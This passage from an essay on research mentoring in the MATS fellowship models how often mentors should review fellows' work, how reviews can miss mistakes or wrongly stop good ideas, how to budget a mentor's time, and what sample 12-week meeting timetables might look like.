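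More importantly, the formula counts working hours. In *The serious people are in War Mode*, a MATS fellow estimates that most fellows worked 10 to 12 hours a day on weekdays in early 2026, plus a few hours at the weekend. Someone working 60 hours a week reaches 31 hours by about Wednesday evening, so they should meet twice a week where a 40-hour fellow would meet weekly.

Preparation time can also change the best interval between reviews a lot. In *Tips On Empirical Research Slides*, Chua and Hughes offer advice from two former MATS fellows. One of them used to spend one to two days on slides for a weekly meeting and later got it down to half a day. If preparation takes 11 hours, a review takes 13 hours of the novice's time and the best interval grows to 32 hours. The novice would then get one review a week instead of the two or three they should get. Some of the fellow's preparation was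 useful in itself, because making slides showed him that he needed more samples or had left out a control. Still, a novice should make slides for at most one review a week and bring raw plots to the others.

### When the mentor can be wrong

On a conceptual project, a review may miss a wrong turn or reject a good idea. Suppose the fellow takes a wrong turn every 160 hours, a review catches half of them, and one review in five wrongly stops good work, losing 200 hours (five weeks). The table shows how the best interval between reviews changes.

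| Fellow | Wrong turn every | Chance of catching it | Chance of stopping good work | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, experiments | 40 hours | 100% | 0 | 15 hours |
| Experienced, experiments | 160 hours | 100% | 0 | 31 hours |
| Conceptual, if reviews only miss mistakes | 160 hours | 50% | 0 | 18 hours |
| Conceptual, if reviews only stop good work | 160 hours | 100% | 20% | 117 hours |
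| Conceptual, with both problems | 160 hours | 50% | 20% | 68 hours |

A mentor who misses mistakes should check work more often, since each meeting is another chance to notice them. If a mentor sometimes stops good work, they should decide less often whether to stop a project. Kaio and Osaki found a partly similar pattern in machine inspection. As false alarms became more common, the best time for the first inspection moved later, from 15.1 to 38.2, although the gaps between later inspections rose and fell.

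The 68 hours is an unsatisfactory compromise, and the formula isn't reliable here because it gives a loss of 76 minutes for every hour of work, which is impossible. So many mistakes are missed that wrong turns are no longer rare, and the formula counts new ones while the fellow is already on the wrong track. It also adds a loss for stopping good work, even though the fellow may not be doing any.

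It is more accurate to follow the same fellow through a 12-week, 480-hour program and count the useful hours left at the end. The next table shows the results for evenly spaced reviews, each of which can stop the project.

| Reviews that can stop the project | Useful hours out of 480 |
|---|---|
| None | 152 |
| 2 | 207 |
| 3 | 210 |
| 6 (about every 68 hours) | 175 |
| 11 (about weekly) | 42 |

Two or three decisions are best, and weekly decisions are far worse than never deciding. Berrade, Scarf and Cavalcante, in *Some insights into the effect of maintenance quality for a protection system*, likewise found conditions under which a machine doesn't benefit from inspection and preventive replacement, when inspectors both miss defects and report false ones. The weekly figure probably overstates the harm in research, because a mentor who has defended an idea for three weeks is less likely to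 drop it in the fourth. But a mentor who asks "should we really be doing this?" at every meeting still runs some of that risk.

The solution is to separate conversations from decisions about whether to continue the project. If the fellow and mentor talk twice a week, and those conversations catch half of the wrong turns without ever ending good work, about 357 of the 480 hours are useful. That estimate is optimistic, since fellows often take a doubt as a final judgment. If one conversation in 50 led the fellow to abandon a good idea, about 75 of those useful hours would be lost. The mentor can reduce the risk by saying, "This is an objection to think about, and we're not deciding anything until week five."

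Economists have reached a similar conclusion about pay. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) uses a theoretical model to show that the best incentives for innovation tolerate early failure, reward long-term success and provide timely feedback. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, people explored more when their pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later success. Fellows mostly care about references and jobs, so the parallel is loose.

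The calculation also wrongly treats every review as an independent chance to catch a mistake. A mentor who shares the fellow's false assumption will miss it however often they meet. The timetable below for conceptual projects therefore includes outside researchers.

### Six hours of a mentor's week

The best meeting schedule for a fellow may take more time than the mentor has. A mentor with another job might have six hours a week, enough for three fellows working separately at two hours each. Each fellow's two hours might include 50 minutes for meetings, 30 for reading results beforehand and 40 for messages.

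Six hours a week could instead cover two pairs of fellows at two and a half hours a pair. That leaves room for Nanda's weekly 90 minutes with each pair if messages and drafts take no more than an hour per pair. The remaining hour is enough to give each of the four fellows a one-hour private meeting every four weeks. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez's guide for his collaborators, asks them to book a one-to-one that often even if there is nothing to discuss, because some problems don't come up in a group.

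With pairs, the mentor can supervise four people instead of three, but on only two projects, and sees less of how each person thinks. Team Shard is closer to the individual arrangement. Turner meets each fellow for about 45 minutes a week and has lunch with the whole team.

A mentor with three novices can't hold nine reviews a week, so other fellows should do some of them. In the formula, a reviewer who catches half of the mistakes is as good as one who catches all of them if each review takes a third as much time. A fellow at the next desk can review that quickly, but would have to do it three times as often, or about every five working hours. The mentor still has to look for the mistakes that two beginners would both miss.

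Six hours is an average. Three fellows who all start open projects on the same Monday will need more than seven hours in the first week. If all three submit full drafts in week 10 and each takes two hours to read, reading them will take the mentor's full six hours. At the start of the program, it's better to set the deadlines three or four days apart.

### Three twelve-week timetables

MATS has scheduled its winter 2027 program for January 19 to April 10, at 40 hours a week for 12 weeks. The timetables below assume a similar program and one full-time fellow with some research experience. They combine the calculation with the earlier advice on meetings, replies and stopping, and nobody has tested them.

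In a specified project, such as repeating the refusal experiment on a newer model, most of the risk comes early. The fellow first has to reproduce the published numbers on the original model, because later results would otherwise be hard to interpret.

| Week | Meetings with the mentor | Longest wait | Continuation decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes on Monday, 20 on Thursday | Same day for a technical fault, from other fellows or an AI assistant; one working day for numbers that don't match | None |
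| 2 | 20 minutes on Tuesday and Friday | As in week 1 | Friday: if the numbers still don't match, make the mismatch the project or choose another method |
| 3–5 | 40 minutes a week | One working day for a surprising result | None |
| 6 | 40 minutes | Two days for comments on the plan | Friday: write up the result, or add an open question |
| 7–9 | 40 minutes a week, or 25 minutes twice a week while a new question is unsettled | One working day for a surprising result | None |
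| 10–12 | 30 minutes a week | Three days for a draft | None |

With an AI agent writing much of the code, the fellow may have the main result by week three or four. The mentor should then bring the week-six decision forward, since the fellow will learn more from a new question than from repeating the experiment on five more models.

An open empirical project needs the most contact at the beginning, while the fellow is still looking for a question.

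| Week | Meetings with the mentor | Longest wait | Continuation decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 minutes on Monday, 25 on Friday | One working day for a surprising result | None |
| 2 | 25 minutes on Tuesday and Friday | As in week 1 | None |
| 3 | 25 minutes on Tuesday and Friday | As in week 1 | Friday: continue, change or stop, using criteria written in advance |
| 4–5 | 50 minutes a week | One working day for a surprising result | None |
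| 6 | 50 minutes | Two days for comments on the research plan | Friday: the last easy chance to change the question |
| 7–8 | 50 minutes a week | Three days for the outline, due in week 8 | None; continue unless the main result collapses |
| 9–10 | 50 minutes a week | Three days for the full draft, due in week 10 | None |
| 11–12 | 25 minutes twice a week | One working day for final changes | Week 11: whether the project deserves an extension |

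A first-time author may well need all four weeks between outline and finished paper. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* estimates that a paper takes two to four weeks or more, and that first-time authors are at the longer end because they discover missing experiments as they write. A fellow who is still running the main experiment in week 10 should aim for a short report instead.

Conceptual work needs regular conversation but few decisions. The mentor meeting and the group discussion should fall on different days, such as Monday and Thursday. The fellow then hears criticism about every 20 working hours, close to the 18 in the calculation.

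| Week | Meetings | Longest wait | Continuation decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fellow writes down their own view of the problem for two days, then 60 minutes with the mentor and 90 with the group | One working day for a factual question | None |
| 2–3 | 60 minutes with the mentor and 90 with the group, each week | One working day for a factual question; half-formed ideas wait for the next meeting | None |
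| 4 | As in weeks 2–3; the fellow sends a summary to two outside researchers | A week for the outside replies | None |
| 5 | As in weeks 2–3 | As in weeks 2–3 | Friday: keep or change the question, after reading both replies |
| 6–8 | As in weeks 2–3; the fellow rereads the week-1 notes in week 6 | As in weeks 2–3 | None |
| 9 | As in weeks 2–3; the fellow sends a second summary | A week for the outside replies | None |
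| 10 | As in weeks 2–3 | As in weeks 2–3 | Friday: pursue the question after the program, or explain in writing why not |
| 11–12 | 60 minutes with the mentor each week; the group reads the draft | Three days for a draft | None |

These decisions concern the whole question, but the fellow can drop a particular definition at any time, using the rule they agreed with the mentor. With three fellows, the schedule takes the mentor six hours in a normal week: an hour alone with each fellow, half an hour reading each fellow's page, and the 90-minute group meeting.

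A beginner on any of the three projects should have an extra 20-minute check each week until about week six. Another fellow can do it if the mentor has no time.

### When to change the interval

After each review, the fellow can note whether it changed anything and how many hours of work they had wasted. Four wrong turns in the first 160 hours would mean one every 40 hours, the same rate as the novice's. If Monday reviews keep finding mistakes made the previous Tuesday, the mentor should add a midweek check before trying anything more elaborate.

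A run of reviews that change nothing is decent evidence that the fellow needs less checking, provided the mentor would have noticed a mistake. Someone who goes wrong once every 40 hours on average has only a 5% chance of getting through three 40-hour weeks without a wrong turn, compared with 47% for someone who goes wrong once every 160 hours. Before cutting back, the mentor should ask somebody else to examine one important result from the raw data. If that person finds a serious flaw, the uneventful reviews are very weak evidence that the fellow needs less checking.

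A fellow who cancels a meeting may be stuck. According to *Why have meetings* (2024), a supervisor's guide for PhD students, many students seem to think that being stuck is a reason not to meet. A fellow who cancels twice because there is "nothing to show" probably needs a short meeting the same day.

An expensive experiment also deserves its own review, even if no meeting is scheduled. The MATS fellow reports that a few others who used reinforcement learning, a way of training models through rewards, spent $40,000 or more on computing in three months. A mistake in a run like that wastes money as well as time, so it is worth spending 15 minutes to check the plan first.

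Meetings are too frequent when the fellow keeps arriving before an experiment has finished, or spends most of a day preparing for each meeting. *What makes for good research managers, mentors, and leaders* warns that a week full of meetings ruins the work of people who need long periods of concentration, and recommends doing much of the communication in writing. The mentor could replace every second meeting with a written update and see whether problems last longer as a result.

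Meetings that always run out of time don't necessarily need to be longer or more frequent. Perez considers it a good sign if an hour a week isn't enough to discuss all of a fellow's results, because it means the fellow is running plenty of experiments and has to pick the ones that matter for the next decision. It's a bad sign if the time is spent working out what the fellow did, in which case better slides or a clearer log would help more than a second meeting.

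Fellows can also start taking wrong turns much more often when their work changes. A fellow who has needed little help for a month may be a beginner again when they start training models instead of prompting them, or move from experiments to a proof. The mentor should go back to meeting twice a week for the first two weeks of the new work, then use the fellow's notes from those meetings to choose the next interval.
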